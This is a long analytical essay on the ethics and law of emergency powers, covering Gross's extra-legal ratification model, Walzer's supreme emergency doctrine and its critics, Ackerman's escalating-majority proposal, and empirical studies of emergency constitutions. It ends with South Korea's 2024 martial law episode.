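Delay can distort the judgement in other ways. In New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. A court fined him $1,000, which he paid himself. Congress refunded the money 29 years later, after he had served two terms as president. By then it would have been hard to judge his conduct in New Orleans apart from the rest of his career.

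Elections are a particularly poor way to ratify a single act. Someone who deplores torture may still vote for the president who authorised it because she prefers his economic policy. Public inaction can also amount to approval. Gross says that if the public declines to decide, officials may still face legal penalties, but someone has to prosecute them, and prosecutors often belong to the same executive.

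Majorities may also be willing to give up rights that they do not expect to need. During the Second World War the American army forced people of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the Pacific coast, and most voters did not risk the same treatment. Gross sets no limit on what the public may ratify, and relies on Judge Learned Hand's remark that when liberty dies in people's hearts, no constitution or court can save it. That may be true, but an unpopular minority needs protection most when the majority's commitment to liberty is weak.

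### What the victims are owed

McCardle argues that people harmed by the executive need a final ruling from a court, partly because a public finding that officials wronged them restores some of their dignity. Under Gross's model, a victim might win her case and then see the press condemn the verdict and the legislature indemnify the man who tortured her. She would keep her damages, but the public would have withdrawn much of the recognition that came with them.

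Gross replies that ratification need not prevent victims from being compensated. In Little's case, the Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded damages, and Congress later used public money to relieve the captain of the cost without disturbing the ruling. Other acts of indemnity have been much less fair to victims. The American statute of March 1863 that allowed the president to suspend habeas corpus also gave officials immunity from lawsuits. If ratification is to be defensible at all, it should relieve the official without closing the courts to the person she harmed.

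McCardle also accuses Gross of assuming utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The charge is only half right. Gross answers the obvious question by asking what benefits the greatest number, but he raises the tragic question because that answer leaves something out. This distinction may matter little to the woman in the ticking-bomb case, since the investigators fully consider her rights only after they have tortured her.

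McCardle would let the executive act against ordinary law only if a court found the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. That would give victims the authoritative ruling he thinks they deserve, but it would also create the kind of judicial precedent that Gross wants to avoid.

### Whether extra-legal action seeps too

Gross's argument about precedent owes much to Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast. Jackson thought an unconstitutional military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but a judgement upholding it would establish a permanent principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. An openly illegal act gives later officials no such legal support.

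Loevy reports the obvious reply, that there is no reason to expect extra-legal action to carry over into normal times any less than legal action does. The reply is strong, because only one of Gross's mechanisms depends on courts. If judges never approve torture, they create no precedent for it. But officials can get used to torturing suspects, and the public can get used to hearing about it. An agency that has set up secret prisons and trained interrogators still has them when the crisis is over. When investigators torture a suspect and keep their jobs, their colleagues also learn to expect the same treatment, even though the ban on torture has not changed.

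Ratification can add to the problem of normalisation. Gross acknowledges that the public may respond to an illegal act by changing the law, which would turn a political precedent into a legal one. He thinks this is acceptable because citizens would have debated it first. But British and Israeli legislators also debated some of the measures he cites as examples of normalisation.

Gross admits that his model also relies on separating emergencies from normal times. He argues that it relies on this less than the other models do, because officials who must break the law and answer for it will use emergency powers less often, so less of that use will spread into normal times. His defence against normalisation therefore depends on the threat of punishment, which an official largely escapes if she calls her act lawful or keeps it secret.

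## Walzer on supreme emergency and doing wrong to save a community

The American political theorist Michael Walzer asks whether a leader may ever break a moral rule to save the community. Gross's investigators break a law and then leave the public to decide what should happen to them, but Walzer is concerned with a rule that no legislature can repeal. A statute might allow a wartime government to bomb a city full of civilians, parliament might approve the order and the courts might uphold it, and the bombing could still be murder. Walzer's question is the same whether the constitution gives power to a king, a president or a cabinet.

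Civilian immunity is the rule against deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. It belongs to just war theory, which judges whether a state may go to war separately from how it may fight. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer bases civilian immunity on individual rights. Civilians have done nothing to lose their right to life, and they keep it even if their government started the war. But he allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill.

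### When an emergency becomes supreme

First, the danger must be imminent. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, explains that fear of what an enemy may do later is not enough. The danger must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Walzer has in mind a defeat that would lead to massacre or enslavement, whereas a country that loses a war usually survives with less territory, money or influence. Finally, the government must have no other means of fighting and winning.

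Walzer first applies these conditions to a danger that faced most of Europe, then asks whether a threat to one nation could be enough. According to *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011), he is inclined to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry".

### The bombing of German cities

In the second half of 1940, when Britain seemed close to defeat, Churchill's government began to attack German cities. Walzer assumes that Britain stood alone and that its bombers were its only means of striking back. He admits that both assumptions simplify the history. On those assumptions, he thinks the government was right to bomb civilians, because Nazism was "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives" and its victory was a real possibility.

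The justification lasted only as long as the danger. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Germany had suffered its first serious defeats, so Britain no longer needed to kill civilians to avoid losing. The raids continued almost until the end of the war. Walzer condemns the later ones, including the destruction of Dresden in February 1945, so he excuses only a small part of the killing.

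Walzer gives no exact date for the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* puts it at about the end of 1941, while Primoratz describes Britain as still apparently facing the emergency in early 1942. A government would have to choose a day to call off the raids, even if historians can leave the date open.

Walzer also condemns the American atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, reports the American prediction that continuing the war by ordinary means would kill a million more American soldiers and even more Japanese soldiers, against perhaps 200,000 civilians killed by the bombs. Walzer replies that the United States was choosing between two of its own possible actions, whereas Britain in 1940 was trying to prevent something Germany would do. Truman could have fought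 on or tried to negotiate, and his country was not facing defeat, so there was no supreme emergency despite the number of deaths predicted.

### Dirty hands

Walzer holds that the early bombing was both right and a crime. In *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973), he had already tried to explain how an act can be both. In one example, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising a dishonest local party boss school construction contracts for the next four years. In another, which resembles Gross's ticking bomb case, a politician who won power by promising to end a colonial war must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders it anyway.

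Walzer thinks both men do what they should and both are guilty of a moral wrong. He adds that we want this candidate to make the deal because he has scruples about it. Someone without scruples might well make the same deal when winning the election did not justify it.

Utilitarians reject this account. They argue that if torture has the best results, it is right, and the politician has nothing to be guilty of. They see moral rules as useful summaries of experience that a careful person may set aside in an unusual case. Walzer answers that people do not defend themselves this way. When they break a serious rule for a good reason, they often offer a justification, which denies fault, together with an excuse, which admits it. Hamlet tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." He expects the kindness to justify what he says to her, but he admits that he is being cruel.

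A utilitarian may reply that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer thinks a leader who accepted this explanation would stop feeling guilty, because he would believe he had done nothing wrong. He imagines a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks and nobody knows which. A man who thinks the execution is right but hates killing may reasonably take comfort from the chance that his rifle holds a blank. Another man thinks the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding political reason. If the same chance comforts him, he was never serious about the prisoner's innocence.

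These examples describe the experience of guilt very well, but they do not prove that the acts were wrong. A utilitarian can insist that decent people sometimes feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong.

Walzer also wants guilt to have consequences. He distrusts the tragic leader described by the German sociologist Max Weber, who suffers inwardly, because such a leader decides for himself how much to suffer. Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose Russian terrorists accept execution for the killings they commit. But there is usually nobody to punish a politician who did wrong for reasons of state. Gross's ratification after the fact would partly fill that gap. Britain did something like it when it refused a peerage to Arthur Harris, the head of its bomber force, though it honoured other well-known commanders. Walzer approves of the refusal, but according to Colaner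 he thinks Churchill should have shared the disgrace.

### From school contracts to the death of a community

In 1973 Walzer wrote that it was often right for politicians to get their hands dirty. His later essay "Emergency Ethics", collected in 2004, is much stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that dirty hands are not permissible when anything less than "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake. By that standard the school contracts are plain corruption. The bombs in the apartment buildings threaten many lives but not the whole community, so they would not justify torture either.

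The change protects Walzer from the charge that he excuses everyday wrongdoing, but it also makes his argument depend heavily on the value of a community's survival. He argues that no government may put the life of the community at risk if some action, even an immoral one, would avoid or reduce the danger. A private person who refuses to kill the innocent may be accepting only his own death, while a leader who refuses accepts death for everyone else as well.

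Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Civilians have a right that nobody deliberately attack them, and the ordinary advantages of winning a war cannot override it.
2. The destruction of a political community is so great a loss that preventing it can override that right.
3. Preventing such a loss is the first duty of the community's leaders.
4. Sometimes the danger is imminent and killing civilians is the only means of preventing it.
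5. Overriding a right does not cancel it, so a leader who does this is guilty of a wrong.

Walzer concludes that a leader in this position must order the killing and is guilty of it.

### Why a community's survival should outweigh innocent lives

Ordinary self-defence does not allow a man attacked by a murderer to use an innocent bystander as a shield. Walzer accepts this and says that the difference between the man and a nation may be only the number of lives at stake. Yet his judgement on Hiroshima shows that numbers are not enough for him. He relies more on the idea that a community joins the living to their ancestors and descendants. When it is destroyed, a way of life disappears along with the people who shared it.

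The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Walzer conflates the lives of a community's members with the survival of their way of life. An occupied country may lose its independence and its free press, but its people often adapt and may recover. It is hard to see why they would be permitted to kill thousands of families abroad to avoid this. The British case involves the same confusion, since a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British.

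One defence of Walzer is that communities matter only because of what they do for individuals. *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* (2017) argues that a community shapes its members' identity, so they have an interest of the highest order in belonging to one that governs itself. This argument answers critics who accuse Walzer of caring more about communities than about people, but it does much less to justify the bombing, because the people in the bombed city have the same interest and are also about to lose their lives.

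Leaders owe their own citizens more than they owe strangers. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, describes a supreme emergency as a choice between people to whom a state has a specific duty and people to whom it has only a general one. He thinks we already understand the rules for violating some people's rights to protect others, and that these rules cover supreme emergencies. But the special duties of a job usually give way when innocent lives are at stake. A California court held that a university counsellor should have warned a woman, or her family, that his client planned to kill her, even though he had learned of the plan in confidence. Walzer needs a leader's special duty to citizens to justify killing innocent people, and the general idea of special duties does not explain why it would.

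Primoratz keeps the exception but narrows it. He would consider attacks on civilians only to prevent the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land, which he calls moral disasters. He leaves out enslavement because the enslaved can still hope for freedom. The threat to Britain does not meet this test, and he regards the bombing of Germany as an atrocity from the beginning. His version is easier to apply than Walzer's and fits better with the idea that only an irreparable loss could outweigh so many lives.

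The American philosopher John Rawls also accepted a supreme emergency exemption, saying he followed Walzer. But in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he justified the early bombing on the grounds that Nazism threatened evil to civilised life everywhere and endangered constitutional democracy. He did not mention Britain's survival as a separate community. Taken literally, his account might give no exemption to a small people facing extermination if the rest of the world were safe. It also leaves less room for national self-interest, since a government could not appeal only to the value of its own traditions.

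C.A.J. Coady, whose argument Primoratz reports, asks why only states should be exempt from respecting civilian immunity in a supreme emergency, since a stateless people can also face extermination. Walzer later conceded that terrorism by a stateless group might be justified against genocide, though he denied that any recent terrorists had faced one. Coady argues that if stateless peoples qualify, large companies and desperate individuals may demand the same exemption, and an exception that seemed tolerable because it was rare would become common. He would therefore make civilian immunity absolute. Primoratz seems right to reply that a company is not a people, so the exemption can include stateless peoples without extending to companies.

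Under an absolute ban, a community may sometimes have to submit to defeat and perhaps destruction, a consequence that Christopher Toner accepted in his 2005 criticism of Walzer and Rawls. Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived the Nazi camp at Belsen, reasoned similarly. In her diary she recorded an argument with a fellow prisoner who thought that the need to survive had suspended morality there. She refused to betray her principles to save her own life. But a leader who followed her example would be making that choice for other people, including children who had never agreed to die for a principle.

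### Whether an aggressor could use the same argument

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether an enemy could also invoke the supreme emergency exemption. Walzer's defenders can reply that the exemption is only for states fighting a just war. An aggressor that fears destruction can normally remove the danger by ending its attack.

That reply fails if surrender would lead to a massacre. The children of an aggressor nation have as strong a right to life as anyone else, and their leaders could then meet every condition for the exemption except a just cause. Anyone who denies them the exemption must admit that it depends partly on who was to blame for the war, not only on how much a people stands to lose.

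Nearly every government believes that its cause is just. Bellamy suggests that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have claimed that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would bring massacre and forced expulsion. He does not find the claim very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine allows them to make it. Stephen Nathanson, another critic Primoratz discusses, notes that after September 2001 many Americans felt their civilisation was under threat, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about theirs. Primoratz answers that people can misapply any rule, which is true, but few rules can be misapplied to justify destroying a city.

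Waldron reads Walzer as considering what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on war are no longer viable. On this reading, Walzer is not proposing to change the laws of war. They would still condemn both sides for attacking civilians, though a leader might persuade himself that he had moral permission to do so.

### Why only intended killing counts

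Walzer's exception concerns deliberate attacks on civilians. Just war theory already allows an army to bomb an arms factory even if it foresees that people living nearby will die, as long as their deaths are not its aim or out of proportion to the military gain. This applies the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Walzer thinks the usual version is too lenient, and he requires soldiers to accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians.

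Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer defines supreme emergency too narrowly. In Neu's view, a leader faces one whenever he has moral reasons to do something that he knows will kill innocent people, whether or not he intends their deaths. Neu concludes that if such emergencies exist, any situation in which a state can justifiably fight a war must be one of them.

Intention makes some difference. A raid on an arms factory still succeeds if everyone nearby escapes, while a raid meant to terrify a city succeeds by hurting the people in it. We can learn something about the government's plan from this difference, and it gives the crew of the first raid a reason to aim carefully, but it does nothing for a family killed in either raid.

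Neu's objection is also a problem for some critics of Walzer. Bellamy would never allow a deliberate attack on civilians, but he would let a government in a supreme emergency take greater risks with their lives when it attacks military targets. On Bellamy's account, such a government might kill many people around railway yards without doing wrong. Walzer would at least want the government to be troubled by the deaths, because he requires it to make an active effort to save civilians as well as not intend to harm them.

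### Whether the position is paradoxical

Walzer admits that his position is "provocative and paradoxical". He says that the same act can be wrong and still be what a leader ought to do. The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen calls this a conceptual confusion. In his view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Those who think civilian immunity is absolute also avoid the paradox, because they deny that the bombing could be right.

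Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer, describes a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is wrong. He argues that we may excuse a nation that kills civilians to survive because it acts under extreme pressure, as we might excuse a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that governments do not make these decisions in mortal terror. British leaders discussed the bombing in committees, where they could weigh the alternatives, and anyone too frightened to do so would have had to leave. Since duress can excuse only those who could hardly have chosen otherwise, Orend's account does not fit the British bombing, which he uses to illustrate it.

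Colaner's more practical worry is that a theory that forbids killing civilians and then permits it in a crisis seems to concede the point to people who hold that "war is hell", meaning that the side with the just cause may do whatever brings victory closer. He proposes that a state fighting a just war must always use the least force that will achieve victory. This rule removes the paradox, but it may also leave civilians unprotected. If the American casualty forecasts were accurate, it could favour the atomic bomb.

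Bellamy argues that the exception contradicts the rest of Walzer's theory, which treats civilian rights as nearly absolute and rejects utilitarian arguments for killing. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by pointing to his pluralism. A pluralist, who thinks morality has several sources, can decide nearly every case by rights and the most extreme ones by consequences. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also confirms that civilian rights are conditional.

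Walzer can also avoid contradiction if "right" and "wrong" are answers to different questions, as in the distinction Gross borrowed from Nussbaum. The bombing may be the best choice available and still violate what the government owes to the people it bombs. Their surviving relatives would then have a real complaint against the leader, even though he had no better option. Primoratz would call the proper response regret and drop the language of dirty hands. But regret is a weak word for what a leader should feel after burning a city, and it does not explain why he should forgo honours or accept any other penalty.

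### Whether leaders can know that the conditions hold

A government in danger has to judge how close defeat is, what the enemy would do afterwards, whether it has another way to fight and whether killing civilians would work. Bellamy concentrates on the last two and draws his evidence from Britain's air force, the RAF. In 1918 the chief of the air staff was already recommending attacks on densely populated industrial centres to break workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF after the First World War, said that the army's aim was to defeat the enemy's army. "Ours is to defeat the enemy nation," he said. By 1940 the RAF had favoured this kind of war for about twenty years, so it is not surprising that ministers saw few other options.

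Some officers had proposed alternatives to bombing cities. In lectures between 1931 and 1934, Wing Commander John Slessor argued that aircraft would do more good by attacking an enemy army's supply lines, transport and headquarters. Bombing cities also did not achieve what its supporters had promised. German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level.

Some of this is hindsight. The American air force used Slessor's approach successfully just before the Normandy landings, when a large army was ready to invade, but Britain had no such army in 1940. Ministers also could not have known the production figures for 1944. Bellamy's claim that earlier choices had created the dilemma is more convincing. A government that has spent two decades preparing to bomb cities may truthfully say in a crisis that it has no other means, but it is partly responsible for lacking them.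 The condition that no other means be available should therefore apply to peacetime planning as well as to the decision itself.

Bellamy also points out that nobody can tell until afterwards whether the killing was necessary, so the test gives a leader little guidance at the time. Walzer granted in 1973 that politicians commit crimes they "only think" they ought to commit, and he took this as a reason to give the rules great weight. It is an equally good reason to doubt a leader who claims that every condition is met, particularly one who has controlled the intelligence.

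### A weapon that is five years away

Suppose a country of four million people learns that a larger neighbour is building a weapon that could kill most of them. The neighbour's ruling party has published its plan to exterminate them, and nobody doubts that the party is serious. The weapon will be ready in five years. A minister proposes bombing residential districts in the neighbour's capital now, so that the neighbour's people will turn against their government.

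The danger is grave enough to meet Walzer's standard, and it would meet Primoratz's too. But it is not imminent, so the minister's proposal fails. In five years the country could find allies, build defences or sabotage the programme, or the neighbour's government might fall. The forecast might also be wrong, and an error of a year or two would be ordinary.

The requirement that no other means be available would rule out bombing homes, even if the weapon were a week from completion, as long as the country could attack the factory where engineers were building it. That attack might kill some workers and people living nearby, and the government would have to limit those deaths, but it would not be trying to kill them. If the factory were too deep underground to reach, the government would still have to show that bombing homes had a real prospect of stopping the weapon, since a frightened population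 may rally to its rulers instead.

Now suppose that the neighbour is about to invade and the smaller country cannot stop it by fighting lawfully, but the neighbour wants only a border province and a friendlier government. The danger is imminent and bombing the neighbour's capital is the last resort, but the government still may not do it, because it faces an ordinary defeat, however bitter. Of the three conditions, a patriotic government would find it hardest to accept that the threat must be worse than ordinary defeat.

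The case is harder if the country can act now or not at all. In a year the neighbour's new air defences will make any attack impossible, and four years after that the weapon will be ready. Walzer's conditions require the government to wait until the danger is imminent, by which time it can no longer prevent it. This is defensible because a prediction about what another state will do in five years is poor grounds for killing its citizens today, and governments that fear a rival can usually describe the present as their last chance. But if the prediction is correct, four million people will die because the government followed the rule.

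Walzer himself faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each faced possible destruction at any time, for an indefinite period. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, recalls that Walzer reluctantly approved of deterrence, although it rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," Walzer wrote. He could argue that making the threat was much less bad than carrying it out, and that no other protection was available. But the threat was a normal part of defence policy for decades, which is hard to reconcile with an exception meant for a brief and desperate moment.

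## Rules for starting, checking and ending emergencies, and whether they work

Walzer leaves leaders to judge whether the conditions for a supreme emergency hold. Legal rules can instead let other people refuse a declaration of emergency, supervise what the government does under it and end the emergency. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether governments obey such rules and what happens when they do.

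### Two ways to delegate emergency power

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) contrasts two models of emergency government. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution provides for a temporary transfer of power to the executive, much as Rome's did for its dictators. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute giving the executive special powers and then monitors their use. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that the legislature in this model should also investigate abuses, extend the powers if necessary and perhaps suspend them when the emergency ends.

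Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958, a neo-Roman provision, gives the president emergency powers if a serious and immediate threat to the country has interrupted the normal working of its constitutional authorities. The president both decides whether this has happened and holds the powers, whereas a Roman consul who started a dictatorship had to hand it to someone else. Charles de Gaulle, the only president to use Article 16, did so in April 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for months.

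Canada's Emergencies Act follows the legislative model, in which a statute grants emergency powers. Parliament can tailor the powers to particular dangers and limit each one. But a statute does not expire by default, and Parliament can make powers it granted for a crisis permanent.

After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, French President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 statute, at first for 12 days, and parliament kept extending it until 2017. According to Temple University, parliament then made several of the emergency powers permanent just as they were about to expire, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship. France's highest administrative court had promised to apply the strictest scrutiny to such measures, but an analysis of court decisions found a lower standard in nearly half of the cases. A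 stricter rule on ending the state of emergency would not have stopped parliament from making the powers permanent, because the state of emergency did end.

### Ackerman's escalating majorities

In 2004 the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to continue the longer they last. Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", continuing one would require a rising share of the votes, beyond a bare majority. He was thinking of terrorism, and argued that an attack like that of September 2001 might kill many people but would not overthrow the government, so frightened politicians were the greater long-term danger to liberty.

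Under his plan, the executive could act alone for at most one week if the legislature was in session, or two if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the next two 70 percent, and every two-month period after that 80 percent. The table applies these rules to a legislature of 100 members who all vote, with a first approval lasting two months.

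| Vote | When it takes place | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Within a week | 51 | 50 |
| Second | After about two months | 60 | 41 |
| Third | After about four months | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | After about six months, then every two months | 80 | 21 |

Suppose the governing party has 65 seats and its members always vote together. It can approve the emergency and extend it once on its own. After about four months it needs five votes from other parties, and after about six months, fifteen.

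Ackerman expects a government to behave better from the start if it knows it will soon need its opponents' votes. The escalator also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak. They can vote for the emergency at first, when opposing it would not have stopped it, and later vote against extending it while pointing out that they supported it twice.

A government that lost a vote to extend an emergency might declare a new one the next day and start again at 51 votes, so Ackerman would start the threshold for a new declaration at its last level and lower it by one step every two months. To keep a government from hiding its mistakes from the legislators whose votes it needs, he would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency and immediate access to every government document.

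Under the final rule, which requires 80 votes out of 100, 21 members could take away the government's powers while attacks were still going on, or demand unrelated favours in exchange for their votes. Ackerman accepts some of this risk because he designed the plan for occasional terrorist attacks, not for a struggle in which the state might fall. He thinks a legislature facing repeated and devastating attacks might well find the 80 votes. But a country that adopted his plan would need looser rules for an invasion, and its government would then have a reason to describe terrorism as war.

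The escalator also applies only to the formal emergency. A majority that expected to lose the third vote could do what the French parliament did and write the powers it wanted into ordinary law, which would take only 51 votes.

### What constitutions say

Bjørnskov and Voigt's index compares how much emergency power different constitutions give the executive. It averages six scores, each from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more power. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and which grounds count. The other three measure what the government gains from declaring one: whether it can suspend rights, dissolve parliament, and censor the press or take property without proper compensation.

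For example, suppose a constitution lets the prime minister declare an emergency without anyone's approval, which scores 1 on each of the first two parts. It allows emergencies only for war or natural disaster, which scores 0. The government may suspend some rights, which scores about 0.67, but may not dissolve parliament, censor the press or seize property, which scores 0 on each of the last two parts. The total is about 2.67, and dividing it by six gives 0.44.

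Suppose that in another country only the legislature can declare and approve an emergency, again only for war or natural disaster. Once it has done so, the government may suspend some rights, dissolve the legislature, censor the press and seize property. This constitution also scores 0.44, though emergencies there are hard to declare but easy to abuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt weight the six parts equally because there is no accepted theory of which matters most. They also report separate scores for the two halves of the index, which are more useful for judging a particular constitution.

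They use the index and other datasets to trace how constitutional rules have changed. The figures in this table come from different samples of countries, so each row is best read on its own.

| Rule | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% in 1950 | 81% in 2017 |
| The constitution makes the legislature responsible for declaring one | 4.2% in 1979 | 10% in 2010 |
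| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% in 1950 | 56% in 2017 |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 3.9% in 1979 | 15% in 2017 |
| Emergencies have a time limit, and the legislature must approve extensions | Just under 19% in 1979 | 35.9% in 2017 |
| The constitution protects certain rights from suspension | 5.2% in 1979 | Almost 26% in 2010 |

All of these changes except the one in the first row restrain the executive. Yet Bjørnskov and Voigt find that, overall, emergency constitutions have given executives more power since 1950. One reason is that new states often let a single person declare an emergency. Ghana's constitution of 1957, the year of its independence, scored 0.14, while its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government declare an emergency, scored 0.51. Constitutions also list more grounds for an emergency, about 1.7 on average in 2011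 compared with one in 1950.

Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31 on the index. A constitution's emergency rules are therefore a poor indicator of how free a country is, and if democracies behave better in a crisis, the text of those rules is probably not the main reason.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also sort 351 past and present constitutions into six families with a statistical method called cluster analysis, which puts similar cases together. They name the families after their most obvious features:

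- **Domestic security:** These constitutions tend to be long and detailed. Poland's of 1997 is one.
- **Middle of the road:** These are close to average on most points, like Spain's of 1978.
- **Serious on rights:** These tightly limit the suspension of rights. The United States constitution belongs here.
- **Current design:** Many of these are fairly recent, including Russia's of 1993.
- **Strong legislature:** These make an emergency relatively hard to declare, as in West Germany's constitution of 1949.
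- **Rights suspenders:** These allow the government to suspend rights broadly, as in the French constitution of 1958, and have the highest average score, 0.49.

The families describe individual constitutions only roughly. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, although it belongs to the strong-legislature family, whose average is only about 0.25. Bjørnskov and Voigt admit that this family and the rights suspenders may be less clearly defined than the other four.

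### Whether governments obey the rules

About 13 percent of the 853 declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues studied were unlawful. A government could break the constitution by declaring the emergency improperly, ignoring constitutional limits during it, or continuing it for too long. Autocratic governments broke the constitution more often than democratic ones.

Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful if the constitution required a second chamber of parliament to approve them. This may partly reflect stricter rules rather than worse conduct by governments, because each additional requirement gives leaders another way to break the law. For example, a president who declares an emergency without consulting the senate violates the constitution only if it requires that consultation.

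That explanation does not fit another of their results. Among the 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. This is surprising, because a government with many lawful grounds has less need to break the rules. Perhaps leaders with many grounds to choose from become less careful about the other requirements, but this can't be confirmed from the data. Unlawful emergencies were also more common in countries hit by recession.

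At least 125 national governments declared an emergency over COVID-19. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies than autocracies, a reversal of the pattern before the pandemic. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Democratic governments may have had more legal limits to break when they closed schools and borders within days, while autocrats could often do the same under their ordinary powers.

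The rules on declaring an emergency do influence governments, though perhaps least during political turmoil, when that influence matters most. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found that governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters when doing so was politically easier, but that ease made no such difference during political turmoil. A president who fears losing power may want emergency powers badly enough to declare an emergency whatever the political consequences.

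### Whether emergency powers save lives

The usual defence of emergency powers is that they let a government act quickly and so save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt wanted their index to help test this, and natural disasters are a fairly good test because no government can cause an earthquake to claim emergency powers. They compared up to 1,511 cases from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each case was a year in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of a country's people. They measured a disaster's severity by the number of people affected, and controlled for population, income, region and type of government.

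When disasters were equally severe, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more powers during an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall. As disasters became more severe, governments with greater emergency powers also committed more violations of people's physical security, such as torture or political imprisonment.

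Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret these results as evidence that emergency powers cause harm. They suggest that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims, and point out that countries exposed to more disasters do not write systematically different emergency rules. This interpretation is possible, but the study cannot establish it. Even if earthquakes strike more or less at random, countries with different constitutions may also differ in other ways that affect the death toll. For example, a country that gives its leaders sweeping powers may also neglect its building inspectors, hospitals or local governments. The researchers' statistical adjustments can remove only the differences they measured.

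The association was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which strengthens this doubt. If misused emergency powers were killing people, we would expect a stronger effect when those powers were in force. The constitution may partly reflect how a country is governed, though leaders may also act on powers they have not formally invoked.

The evidence still matters for constitutional design, because advocates of more executive power in disasters usually promise that it will save lives, and the researchers did not find this benefit in two decades of disasters. Drafters should therefore ask for a specific reason for each power, which is easy to give for commandeering boats during a flood but hard to give for censoring newspapers.

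In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four in every hundred democracies would otherwise have eroded, seven would do so under an emergency.

Emergencies and democratic decline are probably linked in three ways: emergencies can weaken democracies by removing checks on leaders, a leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy may declare an emergency as one of his first steps, and a severe crisis can cause both. In *Constitutions of Exception*, Katz and McCubbins make the stronger claim that clauses allowing governments to suspend the constitution threaten democratic stability. But removing these clauses would not prevent the wars and uprisings that lead governments to use them, and a government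 without such a clause might act illegally.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to get around a rule requiring him to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before announcing martial law on television. Several later testified that he only told them what he had decided. He notified nine others too late or not at all.

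The rule for ending martial law worked better. The National Assembly's vote forced the cabinet to lift it after about six hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, but the criminal cases took longer. In January 2026 a court sentenced him to five years in prison, and in April an appeals court increased this to seven. The Supreme Court upheld the longer sentence on 9 July, 583 days after the failed declaration (The Korea Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*). He was convicted of violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation to hide this, and using presidential guards to resist arrest, among other offences. When the Supreme Court ruled, he was still appealing a life sentence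 for rebellion.

The duty to consult the cabinet did not stop Yoon that night, because nobody could enforce it in the few minutes before his broadcast, but it later helped to convict him. It is much easier to establish who attended a meeting and what the president told them than whether he honestly saw a crisis. A simple procedural rule can therefore be worth having even if a determined leader will ignore it.

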